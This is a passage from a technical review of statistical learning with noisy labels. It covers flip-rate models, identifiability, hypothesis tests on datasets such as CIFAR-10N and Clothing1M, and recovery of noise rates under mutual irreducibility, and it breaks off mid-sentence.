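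Some decisions need a ranking, such as which ten of a hundred answers to publish. A common measure of a ranking is the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the probability that a random input whose true label is positive ranks above a random input whose true label is negative. Ranking inputs by η(x) maximises the AUC, so ranking them by η̃(x) does too if both posteriors put the inputs in the same order.

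Even if both classes have the same flip rate at each input, ranking inputs by their noisy posteriors can put them in the wrong order. Suppose one group of answers has a true posterior of η(x) = 0.9 and a flip rate of f(x) = 0.4, and another has η(x) = 0.7 and f(x) = 0.05. Their noisy posteriors are 0.58 and 0.68. Both are above 0.5, so both groups get the right class, but the better group ranks lower because reviewers find it harder to judge.

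Menon and colleagues prove that the order survives if the flip rates add up to less than 1 at every input and three further conditions hold:

- Both flip rates depend on the input only through a score that puts inputs in the same order as η(x).
- Neither flip rate falls as the score rises while η(x) is below one half, and neither rises with the score once η(x) is above one half. Errors are therefore most common near the boundary between the classes.
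- The difference ρ₊(x) − ρ₋(x) never rises as the score rises.

The rewritten equation shows why these conditions suffice. Below the boundary, η(x) − ½ is negative, and the noise increases with the score, shrinking this term towards zero and so raising η̃(x). Above the boundary, the term is positive, and the noise decreases with the score, shrinking the term less and so also raising η̃(x). The last condition keeps the added term, (ρ₋(x) − ρ₊(x)) / 2, from falling as the score rises. Under these conditions, a ranking's shortfall from the best true AUC is at most a constant times its shortfall from the best noisy AUC. The constant grows as the largest sum of the flip rates approaches 1.

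Constant flip rates meet all the conditions, even when they are unequal. With ρ₊ = 0 and ρ₋ = 0.4, for example, the ranking is preserved, but the wrong class appears most likely for some inputs. Other kinds of noise can preserve the most likely class but change the ranking.

Menon and colleagues consider noise that peaks at the boundary a reasonable model of human labelling, because people make more mistakes on intrinsically hard inputs. But in this model, an input is hard only if η(x) is near one half. A proof with a well-hidden gap is wrong, so η(x) = 0, and the conditions require reviewers to accept it no more often than they accept wrong answers among the borderline cases.

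They also tested the Isotron, an algorithm that alternates between fitting a linear score and fitting an increasing curve from scores to probabilities. Using images of handwritten sixes and sevens, they removed those nearest the boundary and flipped labels more often for images closer to it. With 44.6% of the training labels flipped, the Isotron classified 80.9% of test images correctly, compared with 68.7% for regularised least squares. With 16% flipped, both scored about 99%. The researchers generated this noise to satisfy their own conditions, so the experiment tests the algorithm but doesn't show how people make labelling errors.

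### Constant but unknown rates

Under class-conditional noise, the threshold (1 + ρ₋ − ρ₊)/2 is a single number for all inputs. The learner might hope to infer it from the overall share of positives. Let p be the true share, which the learner knows from elsewhere, and let p′ be the share of positive noisy labels. They satisfy p′ = (1 − ρ₊)p + ρ₋(1 − p). Using this to eliminate ρ₊ turns the threshold into

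(p′ + ρ₋(2p − 1)) / (2p).

If p = ½, the threshold is p′ and doesn't depend on the unknown rate. With constant flip rates, the same straight-line function converts η(x) to η̃(x) at every input, so it also converts their averages, p to p′. When p = ½, p′ is therefore the value of η̃(x) that corresponds to η(x) = ½.

For any other p, the threshold depends on ρ₋. Suppose that 60% of all answers are correct and reviewers accept 70% overall. The threshold is 0.65 if they reject 10% of correct answers and accept 40% of wrong ones, but 0.625 if they accept every correct answer and 25% of wrong ones. For answers with an acceptance rate of 64%, η(x) is 0.48 in the first case and 0.52 in the second, so the more probable class differs even though both cases fit the noisy labels and the known class balance.

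Bakshi and Maity (2023) give a general theorem for this in *Bayes Classifier Cannot Be Learned from Noisy Responses with Unknown Noise Rates*. They state that when noise is class-conditional with unknown rates and the class balance is known, the Bayes classifier is unique only if there are two equally common classes. However, two accounts give different classifiers only if some inputs have noisy posteriors between the two thresholds, as the answers with 64% acceptance do here.

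Knowing that the classes are equally common does not help identify the most probable class when there are three or more. The proof permutes the true classes in the transition matrix, which leaves their shares equal. The permuted matrix can imply that most labels are wrong, but the only regularity condition, a positive determinant, does not rule out such a matrix. The same problem arises with less noise. Suppose that classes A, B and C are equally common, and that 38% of the labels at some input are A, 22% are B and 40% are C. If there is no noise, C is the most probable class. If labellers instead confuse A and B 20% of the time in each direction, the clean posterior for A is 43%, so A is the most probable. Both accounts fit the data as long as, at every input, neither A labels nor B labels are more than four times as common as the other.

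For balanced true classes, Bakshi and Maity weight each mistake on a positive label by the share of negative labels, and each mistake on a negative label by the share of positive labels, p′. This moves the decision threshold to p′. In a simulation with balanced classes and 2,500 training examples, the resulting classifier matched one trained on the true labels, but it fell short when 35% of examples were positive. Noisy labels alone cannot show whether the true classes are balanced, so that information must come from another source.

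A long line of work estimates constant flip rates from noisy data alone. This is consistent with the theorem because that work adds an assumption, often mutual irreducibility, under which neither class's input distribution contains the other's as a mixture component. In the example above, suppose that acceptance rates range from 40% to 90% across inputs. Under the account with flip rates of 0% and 25%, η(x) stays between 0.2 and 0.87, so each class's distribution contains some of the other's, which mutual irreducibility rules out. That leaves only the rates of 10% and 40%, and the Bayes classifier is identifiable whatever the class balance. Noisy labels cannot confirm the assumption, because both accounts predict the same labels.

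### Relative signal strength

When the flip rates are unequal and unknown, the noisy labels may still point to the right class on most inputs. Zhu and colleagues give the name relative signal strength to the signal that they measure at each input. For two classes it is

M(x) = max{ (η̃(x) − ½) / (η(x) − ½), 0 }.

With equal flip rates it is 1 − 2f(x).

With more than two classes, M(x) is the smallest of a set of ratios, one for each class, with 0/0 counted as infinite. The numerator for class j is the highest noisy probability minus j's noisy probability, and the denominator is the same difference for the true probabilities. If the true probabilities are (0, 1, 0) and the noisy ones are (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), M(x) is (0.6 − 0.3)/1 = 0.3. If the noisy probabilities are instead (0, 0, 1), M(x) is zero.

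A high signal does not require accurate probabilities. Suppose the true probabilities are (0.05, 0.7, 0.25). Noisy probabilities of (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) are closer to them by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, than (0.25, 0.7, 0.05). But the second noisy distribution has a higher signal, 0.69 compared with 0.67, because its most likely class is further ahead of the next most likely class.

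Zhu and colleagues prove that for any classifier and any κ > 0,

excess true error ≤ P(M(X) ≤ κ) + (1/κ) × excess noisy error.

Where the signal exceeds κ, the excess true error from each mistake is at most 1/κ times its excess noisy error. Elsewhere the classifier might be wrong every time, which adds at most the probability of those inputs to the excess true error. The resulting bound can be much tighter than the one that uses only the highest flip rate, ρ_max. Suppose that both classes have a flip rate of 0.49 on 1% of inputs and at most 0.1 on the rest, and that a classifier's excess noisy error is half a percentage point. The bound based on ρ_max then limits the excess true error to 25 percentage points, while the bound based on signal strength limits it to about 1.6.

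For ordinary training, the first term of the bound is at most ε, the allowed share of inputs with a signal of κ or less. The second term is of order (1/κ)√(V/n), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of examples and V measures how flexible the class of rules is. This term shrinks as the sample grows, but if κ is halved, the learner needs four times as many examples for the same guarantee.

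The lower bound for every method has a shrinking term of order (1/κ)√(1/n). The fixed terms of the two bounds differ by a factor of at most 2, so Zhu and colleagues call ordinary training nearly minimax optimal, meaning no method has a much better worst-case guarantee for given ε and κ. The comparison excludes methods that use verified labels or reliable flip rates, which can correct predictions where the noise changes the most likely class.

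Label errors leave the most likely class unchanged at every input under two sets of conditions. If the true class is certain at every input, the most likely class is unchanged exactly when each true class receives its own label more often than any other single label. With ten classes, almost 90% of the labels can then be wrong. If the clean posterior can take any value, the most likely class is unchanged only when, at each input, the wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes and the correct label remains the most common. The overall error rate may vary with the input. For two classes, this second set of conditions gives the label-symmetric model with f(x) below one half.

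### Training as if the labels were clean

Zhu and colleagues tested the approach on images by training a linear classifier on features from a network that had learned without the noisy labels. They first replaced some of the true labels of the CIFAR-10 photographs with wrong ones, spread evenly over the other classes. With features from DINOv2, a large network trained without labels, accuracy was 99.25% with no wrong labels, 99.11% with half of them wrong and 95.50% with 80% wrong. It fell to 76.91% at 85% and 10.13% at 90%, where the labels carry no information.

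They then used labels from human annotators. The table gives the percentage accuracy on true test labels. The ResNet-50 features come from a smaller network trained on the CIFAR images without labels. The last column gives the best result of four specialised methods for noisy labels.

| Training labels | Linear, DINOv2 features | Linear, ResNet-50 features | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
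| CIFAR-10, true labels | 99.25 | 92.48 | not reported |
| CIFAR-10N, aggregated | 98.69 | 91.78 | 97.65 |
| CIFAR-10N, noisiest version | 95.71 | 87.84 | 96.34 |
| CIFAR-100N (100 classes) | 83.17 | 57.95 | 73.79 |

Ignoring the noise beats the specialised methods in most comparisons with DINOv2 features but loses to them by a wide margin with ResNet-50 features, so much of its advantage comes from better features. The drop in accuracy from training on noisy labels instead of true ones is better evidence of the noise's effect. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, where about 40% of the labels are wrong, that drop is only 3.5 points with DINOv2 and 4.6 with ResNet-50.

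How the errors are distributed can matter more than how many there are. In another test, Zhu and colleagues generated errors that depended on the image. Their method reached 98.94% with a fifth of the labels wrong, but only 74.67% with half of them wrong. When half the labels were wrong but the errors were evenly spread, it reached 99.11%.

The approach also depends on a simple classifier. For a small version of DINOv2, fine-tuning the whole network on the same labels after training the linear classifier raised accuracy from 96.09% to 98.23% with true labels, but lowered it from 91.14% to 67.42% with the noisiest human labels. A large network can fit the individual wrong labels, and for a class of rules that flexible, V is too large for the guarantee to be useful.

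Even simple classifiers can gain from accounting for label noise. On the noisiest labels, a sigmoid loss, which should in theory be more robust, reached 96.66% accuracy with DINOv2 features, against 95.71% for cross-entropy. *Self-Ensemble Post Learning for Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) reports a similar gain for small classifiers trained on a network's intermediate features and tested on data from a different distribution. Training directly on the noisy labels gave 83.2% accuracy, and treating the suspect examples as unlabelled gave 85.2%. Despite these gains, ignoring the noise can still be nearly optimal in the worst case.

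### Choosing the target

The choice of target should depend on the decision the learner has to make. The table gives the condition under which noisy labels are enough for each target.

| Decision | Target | What must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, with equal costs | Most likely class | The flip rates are equal at each input and below one half, or η̃(x) is further from one half than half their difference |
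| Select the best of a batch | Ranking | The flip rates are constant, or errors peak at the boundary under the conditions above |
| Accept or reject with unequal costs, or estimate the share of correct answers | Probability | The flip rates are known or identifiable at each input |

A learner should estimate the probability only if the decision requires it, because doing so takes the most information about the noise. The most likely class is the right target when both kinds of mistake are about equally harmful and there is reason to think that labellers err about equally in both directions. If labellers clearly favour one label, but to the same extent on every input, the ranking is safer.

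A reliable ranking can also help when one kind of error is worse than the other. If η̃(x) ranks the inputs in the same order as η(x), a single cutoff on η̃(x) separates the inputs with η(x) above 0.8 from the rest. The learner then needs enough verified labels to locate that cutoff, but doesn't need to estimate the flip rates at every input.

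## Testing whether errors depend on the input

Constant flip rates would preserve the ranking of inputs and, with further assumptions, let a learner recover the clean posterior. But a learner cannot tell whether the rates are constant from data with only one noisy label per input. Any η̃(x) is consistent with both flip rates being zero everywhere and η(x) = η̃(x). Since zero is a constant, class-conditional noise fits every such dataset.

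Repeated labels can show whether errors depend on the input if each input has only one possible true class. Under class-conditional noise, the probability η̃(x) that an input is labelled positive can then take only two values, one for each class. If reviewers accept three answers 20%, 50% and 80% of the time, the noise can't be class-conditional, but measuring those rates takes many verdicts on each answer. Other tests rely on verified labels or on inputs whose true class probabilities are known.

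### Comparing error rates within one true class

If label noise is class-conditional and a learner groups inputs of one true class by any feature, such as length, the groups' error rates will differ only by chance.

Error rates have to be compared within one class. Suppose reviewers always reject 10% of correct answers and accept 40% of wrong ones. Their overall error rate is 16% in a group where 80% of answers are correct and 34% in a group where 20% are correct, even though the noise is class-conditional.

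For example, suppose experts have confirmed that 400 answers are wrong, and a different reviewer judges each one.

| Wrong answers | Number | Accepted | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 200 | 60 | 30% |
| Long | 200 | 90 | 45% |

If both groups had the same flip rate, the best estimate of that rate would be 150/400 = 0.375, and the standard error of the difference would be √(0.375 × 0.625 × (1/200 + 1/200)), or about 0.048. The observed difference of 0.15 is 3.1 standard errors. A difference at least that large would occur by chance about twice in 1,000 trials.

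With 40 answers in each group and the same acceptance rates, the difference would be 1.4 standard errors (p ≈ 0.17), so the test would not reject a constant flip rate. This would be poor evidence that the rate is constant, because the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −6 to 36 percentage points. If the true rates are 30% and 45%, a test at the 5% level detects the difference about 28% of the time with 40 answers per group and about 88% of the time with 200. A non-significant result also applies only to the groups compared. For example, reviewers might treat long and short answers alike but accept more wrong answers when they cite sources.

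A test can find different flip rates for reasons other than the input. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) models a label as the result of the input, the labeller and the context. If the less careful reviewers happened to receive the long answers, the flip rates would differ even if length had no effect. Assigning answers to reviewers at random prevents this. Wen and colleagues compared errors within one class by measuring how often reviewers accepted wrong answers with different supporting arguments.

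### A network that predicted noisy labels too well

Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Class-Conditional Assumption*, tested the assumption on Clothing1M, a set of about a million clothing images in 14 classes with noisy labels. Under class-conditional noise, someone who knows an image's true class learns nothing more about its noisy label from the image itself. The best possible guess is the label that the class receives most often. If class i makes up a share wᵢ of the images, no method can predict the noisy labels with an expected error rate below

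1 − Σᵢ wᵢ maxⱼ T_ij.

Chen and colleagues used verified labels to estimate this minimum at 38.17%. They then trained a network on the noisy labels of 500,000 images, and its error rate on the noisy labels of the remaining images was only 16.05%. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average is likely to differ from its expected value. Here, it implies that the error on m held-out labels falls ε or more below the minimum with probability at most exp(−2mε²). With m at about 500,000 and ε = 0.2212, that probability is below 10⁻²¹²⁵⁰.

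This calculation treats the transition matrix and the class shares as known, although both are estimates. Chen and colleagues estimated the class shares from about 14,000 verified labels, so each share has a standard error of at most 0.4 percentage points, which is too small to explain a gap of 22 points. A systematic problem is a more serious possibility. The verified images might be unlike the rest, or near-duplicates with the same wrong label might appear in both the training and the held-out images. Either problem would have to be widespread to account for the whole gap.

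Chen and colleagues do not analyse the power of their test, and it has no power against some kinds of input-dependent noise. Suppose half of all answers are correct and reviewers reject 10% of them, while the wrong answers have the flip rates in the table above. "Incorrect" is the more common verdict on both short and long wrong answers, so knowing the length does not improve the best guess of the verdict. The lowest achievable error is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.375 = 23.75%, the same as the minimum under class-conditional noise. Even with unlimited data, the test would miss a difference that the comparison of groups detects with 400 answers.

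The test can detect that errors depend on the input only if the most common label on some inputs differs from the most common label for their class. In Clothing1M, always guessing the most common label for the true class would match about 62% of the noisy labels, while the network matched 84%. The extra 22 points can come only from images whose own most common label differs from that of their class, so if the estimates are right, at least 22% of the images are of this kind. If the most common label for each class is also the correct one, a learner that predicts each image's most common noisy label would be wrong on all of them. Zhu and colleagues' corresponding estimate for CIFAR-10N was at most 4%.

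### Tests that use ambiguous inputs

Poyiadzi, Twomey and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise*, propose a test that needs no verified labels. The test assumes that both flip rates are constant and checks whether they are equal. Despite the paper's title, it does not check whether errors depend on the input. An expert supplies inputs with η(x) = ½, where the two true classes are equally likely. (The paper calls these anchor points, which is not the term's usual meaning.) At such an input the noisy posterior is (1 + ρ₋ − ρ₊)/2, which equals ½ only if the flip rates are equal.

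The test fits a logistic regression to the noisy labels and uses it to estimate η̃(x) at the ambiguous input. The statistic z is the distance of that estimate from one half, divided by its standard error, and the test rejects at the 5% level if z is beyond ±1.96. With ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.4, the estimate should be near 0.65, so a standard error of 0.05 gives a z of about 3. If the rates differ by only 0.1, the estimate moves by 0.05 and the same standard error gives a power of about 17%. A power of 80% would need a standard error of about 0.018. (These figures use the same standard error whether or not the rates are equal. The variance that the paper prints for unequal rates shrinks to zero as the rates approach each other, which appears to be a slip.)

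Poyiadzi and colleagues ran simulations with 500 to 5,000 training examples and up to 32 ambiguous inputs. The test had more power with larger samples, more ambiguous inputs and larger differences between the rates. It rejected too often when the supposedly ambiguous inputs had clean posteriors slightly away from one half, but using more of these inputs reduced the problem.

The test also depends on the logistic model fitting the data well. In *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Noise Using Local Maximum Likelihood*, Yang, Poyiadzi and colleagues (2023) generated clean data that a logistic curve fits badly, and the original test falsely rejected its null hypothesis. They avoided these false rejections by fitting a curve locally around each point instead of using a single curve for all the data.

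Yang and colleagues then tried the new version on a two-storey house, where a technician carried sensors from room to room and recorded the location. The classes were the two floors, and readings from the stairs served as the ambiguous inputs. They expected no label noise. The test did not reject when they left the stairs out of the training data. It did reject when they included the stairs, labelled as part of one floor, and used enough stair readings as ambiguous inputs, so the result depended on how they chose to label the stairs.

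Poyiadzi and colleagues suggest extending the method to input-dependent noise by using inputs with several known values of η(x), such as 0.2, 0.3, ..., 0.7. If the flip rates are constant, η̃(x) is a straight-line function of η(x). For example, with ρ₊ = 0.1 and ρ₋ = 0.4, inputs with η(x) of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 have η̃(x) of 0.5, 0.65 and 0.75. If η̃(x) were 0.72 instead of 0.65 for the middle input, the three points would not lie on a line, which would be evidence against constant rates. Poyiadzi and colleagues do not develop this idea into a test, and an expert may find it much harder to identify inputs that are positive exactly 30% of the time than inputs that are equally likely to be either class.

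### How annotators err on small photographs

The best measurements of ordinary annotators use CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of 32-by-32-pixel photographs. For *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), Wei, Zhu and colleagues paid online workers to relabel the training images, producing CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N. For *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), Peterson, Battleday and colleagues had already produced CIFAR-10H, a set of 511,400 labels for the CIFAR-10 test images from 2,571 people. The error rates below all come from Wei and colleagues, who treat the original CIFAR labels as true.

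| Dataset | Labels per image | Images | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N | 3 | 50,000 | 17–18% for single labels, 9.0% for majority votes |
| CIFAR-100N | 1 | 50,000 | 40.2% for 100 classes, 25.6% for 20 broader groups |
| CIFAR-10H | about 51 | 10,000 | about 5% |

Working conditions may explain much of the gap between the 18% and 5% error rates on similar images. CIFAR-10N workers had two minutes to label ten images and could earn a bonus for doing more work, while CIFAR-10H had no time limit and included attention checks. Wei and colleagues attribute the lower rate to such controls. Removing people who failed the checks can't have lowered the rate much directly, since Peterson and colleagues excluded only 14 people.

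Workers also differed in how often they made errors. Wei and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10N images randomly into ten batches, so the batches should have been about equally hard. But the average error rate was about 25% in one and 13% in another.

To test whether errors depended on the image, Wei and colleagues divided each true class into five clusters of similar images and counted how often workers gave each label in each cluster. They also generated artificial labels with the same average transition matrix but no dependence on the image. The distances between human and artificial label frequencies were larger than those between artificial frequencies from repeated clusterings, with p = 1.8 × 10⁻³⁶ for CIFAR-10N and 5.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ for CIFAR-100N.

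These p-values exaggerate the strength of the evidence. Wei and colleagues repeated the procedure ten times with slightly altered images but the same human labels, and the t-test treats the resulting distances as independent.

The test result was not significant for automobiles in CIFAR-10N or for about half the classes in CIFAR-100N. Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that errors in those classes may not depend on the image. But each CIFAR-100N class has only 500 images, or about 100 per cluster. At an error rate of 40%, the difference between two such clusters has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a difference of 10 points.

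Training results give separate evidence of whether errors depend on the input. If human errors were class-conditional, artificial labels with the same transition matrix should be equally hard to learn from. On the noisiest version of CIFAR-10N, ordinary training reached 77.7% accuracy with human labels and 86.7% with artificial ones, a gap several times the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100N, the accuracies were 55.5% and 56.7%, a gap within the variation between runs.

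### What 51 labels per image reveal

CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels per image, enough to examine images individually. If annotators made errors on 5% of labels regardless of the image, all the labels would be correct on only about 7% of images. *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (2026) reports that annotators were unanimous on 35.7% of images, while *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) reports more than 80%. These two figures are hard to reconcile, but both are well above 7%.

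Differences between classes could explain the lower count. If the error rate were 1% in five classes and 9% in the other five, about 30% of images would have unanimous labels under class-conditional noise. The share would exceed 80% only if nearly all the errors fell in one or two classes.

Individual images provide clearer evidence. *Human-in-the-loop* (2023) describes a picture of a deer on which annotators disagreed so widely that their labels did not reveal the correct one, so at least half must have been wrong. Even if people mislabelled every deer image at the same 10% rate, twice the overall average, and their errors were independent, fewer than one in 100 million datasets of 1,000 deer images would contain such an image. Disagreement is also concentrated on few images. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) found that only 886 of the 10,000 images had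 a label entropy (a measure of disagreement) of 0.25 or more.

Some of these apparent errors may be mistakes in the reference labels. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) estimates that an average of at least 3.3% of test labels are wrong across ten widely used datasets, based on people checking labels that an algorithm had flagged as suspicious. In CIFAR-10N, all three workers chose the same label for 60.27% of images, but all three matched the reference label for only 59.79% of all images, so they agreed on a supposedly wrong label for about 240 images. In CIFAR-100N, workers often labelled a man holding a flatfish as "man", which counts as an error because the reference label is "flatfish". If such cases are concentrated among unusual images, they make errors seem to depend on the input more than they do.

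### Text and labels from language models

Evidence on text is less direct. *AlleNoise* (2024) is a text classification dataset with naturally occurring label errors. Human experts determined the true categories. Methods that worked well on artificial noise in the same dataset failed on the real errors. This suggests that the real errors have a different structure, but the comparison does not measure how flip rates vary with the input.

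Two studies collected the kinds of labels needed for a direct test. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation of Text Classifier* (2025) compares ordinary annotators and language models with experts on 18,000 yes-or-no judgements and 12,000 choices among five classes. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compares labels from experts, online workers and language models in four datasets about factual consistency. Both studies focus on overall label quality, but their data could also be used to check whether a language model's error rate varies with length or topic among the items that experts marked "no". *Beyond Accuracy* made this kind of comparison for compliance work that was correct.

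*Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) measures how strongly errors depend on the input. It uses a statistic for how much transition probabilities vary within a class, which is zero under class-conditional noise. The statistic was positive in every artificial dataset tested but did not always increase with the overall error rate, so the error rate alone can't be used to determine how far the noise is from class-conditional.

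### From photographs to expert judgement

The CIFAR results are good evidence that human errors can depend on the input even in a simple task, but much weaker evidence about how experts' errors vary. *CROWDLAB* (2022) describes CIFAR-10 as fairly easy to label and notes that ordinary labelling projects have far more errors and far fewer annotators per item. Peterson and colleagues chose the images partly because their low resolution makes people disagree. An expert checking a proof can see all of it, but may still make a mistake because they lack some knowledge or are persuaded by a faulty argument.

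Medical diagnosis is closer to expert judgement. Zhu, Zhang and Ren call medical imaging a canonical example of errors that depend on the input, but they do not measure the dependence. Repeated labels may also be less informative when they come from experts. Disagreement between people showed that the blurred deer was a hard image, but experts with the same training might all make the same mistake.

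The reference labels pose a further problem. CIFAR's creators searched for pictures of a named class and had students check the results, so the reference labels do not come from the workers being tested. In the text studies, the experts' labels are the reference, so any mistake the experts make is treated as correct.

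## Recovering noise rates with irreducibility and anchor points

Human labels for photographs failed the test for constant flip rates, but some labelling processes come closer to meeting that condition. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) describes an example from nuclear safeguards. A detector near a radioactive source records pulses from neutrons and gamma rays, and physicists want to tell the two apart by the shape of the pulse. Neutrons travel more slowly, so arrival time can serve as a label. Particles that arrive within 5 nanoseconds are mostly gamma rays, and those arriving after 45 to 55 nanoseconds are mostly neutrons. Some labels are wrong because stray particles from the background or from another fission also arrive in these windows. A stray particle's arrival time plausibly has little to do with the shape of its pulse, so the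 flip rate should be about the same for every pulse of a given type.

When flip rates are constant, we can recover them from noisy labels if we also assume, roughly, that each true class has some inputs that almost never come from the other class.

### Contamination shares and flip rates

Let P₁ be the distribution of inputs whose true label is positive, and P₀ the distribution of inputs whose true label is negative. The learner observes neither of them. It observes P̃₁, the distribution of inputs labelled positive, and P̃₀, the distribution of inputs labelled negative. Under class-conditional noise, each observed distribution is a mixture of the two true ones:

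P̃₀ = (1 − π₀)P₀ + π₀P₁

P̃₁ = (1 − π₁)P₁ + π₁P₀.

The contamination share π₀ is the fraction of inputs labelled negative that are truly positive, and π₁ is the fraction of inputs labelled positive that are truly negative. The flip rate ρ₊ is the fraction of truly positive inputs that are labelled negative, and ρ₋ is the fraction of truly negative inputs that are labelled positive. Suppose reviewers accept 1,000 answers and reject 1,000, with π₀ = 0.2 and π₁ = 0.1. They accepted 900 correct answers and 100 wrong ones, and rejected 800 wrong answers and 200 correct ones. They rejected 200 of the 1,100 correct answers, so ρ₊ is 18.2%, and accepted 100 of the 900 wrong answers, so ρ₋ is 11.1%.

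The same contamination shares can occur with quite different flip rates. If the reviewers had accepted 3,000 answers and rejected 1,000, ρ₊ would be 200/2,900, or 6.9%, and ρ₋ would be 300/1,100, or 27.3%. Converting between contamination shares and flip rates requires the overall share of positive labels, which is observable in the data.

Blanchard and colleagues assume that π₀ + π₁ < 1. If both classes and both noisy labels occur, this is equivalent to the usual assumption that the flip rates add up to less than 1, because each condition holds exactly when the true and noisy labels are positively correlated.

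### Two problems with one unknown distribution each

Each of the two equations contains both unknown distributions. Blanchard and colleagues eliminate one of them. The equation for P̃₁ gives P₁ = (P̃₁ − π₁P₀)/(1 − π₁), and substituting this into the equation for P̃₀ gives

P̃₀ = (1 − κ₀)P₀ + κ₀P̃₁, with κ₀ = π₀/(1 − π₁).

The same steps with the classes exchanged give

P̃₁ = (1 − κ₁)P₁ + κ₁P̃₀, with κ₁ = π₁/(1 − π₀).

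Each equation now has one unknown distribution and one unknown weight, so the learner can work on them separately. The two weights determine the contamination shares:

π₀ = κ₀(1 − κ₁)/(1 − κ₀κ₁) and π₁ = κ₁(1 − κ₀)/(1 − κ₀κ₁).

Liu and colleagues prove that identifying these weights is equivalent to identifying the two flip rates.

Finding such a weight is known as mixture proportion estimation. The general problem is to estimate κ in F = (1 − κ)G + κH, given samples from the distributions F and H but none from G. This is impossible without an assumption about G, because some of H's share can always be counted as part of G instead. For example, if F is 70% G and 30% H, it is also 20% H and 80% a mixture of G and H, one eighth of which is H.

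### Irreducibility and the largest possible share

G is irreducible with respect to H if G contains no share of H, meaning that G cannot be written as γH + (1 − γ)F′ for any distribution F′ and any γ above zero. In that case, κ equals κ*(F|H), the largest share of H that F could contain.

If F and H have densities f and h, this largest share is the smallest value of f(x)/h(x) among the inputs that can occur under H. Strictly, it is the infimum, ignoring sets of inputs with probability zero. Subtracting κh from f must not leave a negative density at any input, so κ cannot exceed this ratio anywhere. When κ equals the smallest ratio, the remainder can still be rescaled into a valid distribution.

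Two distributions are mutually irreducible if each is irreducible with respect to the other. Blanchard and colleagues prove that if π₀ + π₁ < 1 and the true distributions P₀ and P₁ are mutually irreducible, then

κ₀ = κ*(P̃₀|P̃₁) and κ₁ = κ*(P̃₁|P̃₀).

Everything on the right-hand side is observable, so the contamination shares and both true distributions are identifiable.

Suppose, for example, that the reviewers' answers fall into three records, A, B and C. Wrong answers have the distribution P₀ = (0.8, 0.2, 0) and correct answers have P₁ = (0, 0.3, 0.7). Mixing these distributions with π₀ = 0.2 and π₁ = 0.1 gives the two observed distributions.

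| | Record A | Record B | Record C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, P₀ | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Correct answers, P₁ | 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Rejected answers, P̃₀ | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.14 |
| Accepted answers, P̃₁ | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.63 |
| Ratio P̃₀/P̃₁ | 8 | 0.759 | **0.222** |
| Ratio P̃₁/P̃₀ | **0.125** | 1.318 | 4.5 |

The learner sees only the last four rows. The smallest ratios are κ₀ = 0.222, at record C, and κ₁ = 0.125, at record A. The formulas then give

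π₀ = 0.222 × 0.875 / 0.972 = 0.2 and π₁ = 0.125 × 0.778 / 0.972 = 0.1,

which are the original shares. Removing 0.222 × P̃₁ from P̃₀ leaves (0.622, 0.156, 0), and dividing by 0.778 returns P₀ = (0.8, 0.2, 0).

The learner can also use these shares to correct a measured error rate. The rule that predicts "correct" for records B and C disagrees with the reviewers on 36% of the answers they rejected, but many of those answers were correct. Its true error rate on wrong answers is (0.36 − 0.222 × 0.92)/0.778 = 20%, where 0.92 is the share of accepted answers for which it predicts "correct". Blanchard and colleagues applied this correction to the nuclear data and found that their classifier was considerably more accurate than it had appeared when measured against the noisy test labels.

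To choose a classifier, the learner should convert the shares into flip rates and use the threshold (1 + ρ₋ − ρ₊)/2 on the noisy posterior. With equal numbers of accepted and rejected answers, the threshold is 0.465. Blanchard and colleagues give a different formula, (½ − π₀)/(1 − π₀ − π₁), which comes to 0.429 here. Their derivation assumes that the share of wrong answers among accepted ones is the same at every input, but under class-conditional noise that share varies. At record C, for instance, it is zero because every answer there is correct.

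### What happens when irreducibility fails

Now suppose that some wrong answers look like the best correct ones, so that P₀ = (0.8, 0.1, 0.1). Wrong answers now occur everywhere that correct ones do, and one seventh of P₀ could be a copy of P₁. With the same contamination shares, the observed distributions become P̃₀ = (0.64, 0.14, 0.22) and P̃₁ = (0.08, 0.28, 0.64). The smallest ratios are 0.344 and 0.125, and the formulas give π₀ = 0.314 and π₁ = 0.086 instead of the true values, 0.2 and 0.1.

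The method also returns P₀ = (0.933, 0.067, 0), which puts no wrong answers at record C. If reviewers accept half of all answers, the learner estimates that 61% of answers are correct, instead of the true 55%. At record C, it estimates a clean posterior of 1 instead of 0.90. It treats convincing wrong answers as correct ones that the reviewers rejected by accident.

For continuous inputs, whether the condition holds can depend on the tails of the distributions. Two normal distributions with equal variances and different means are mutually irreducible, because the ratio of their densities falls towards zero in one direction and grows without limit in the other. If P₁ has the larger variance, the ratio of P₁ to P₀ grows in both tails and has a positive minimum in between, so P₁ contains some share of P₀. With standard deviations of 1 for P₀ and 2 for P₁, that share is 26% when the means are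 2 apart and 0.1% when they are 6 apart. A violation can therefore be too small to matter. (One sentence in Blanchard and colleagues reverses the condition on the variances. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, state it correctly: G is irreducible with respect to H if H has at least as large a variance.)

### The noisiest explanation that fits

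In the example where irreducibility fails, the true shares (0.2, 0.1) and the recovered shares (0.314, 0.086) predict the same data. Blanchard and colleagues describe all the pairs that do so. If κ₀ and κ₁ now stand for the two smallest ratios, a pair fits when

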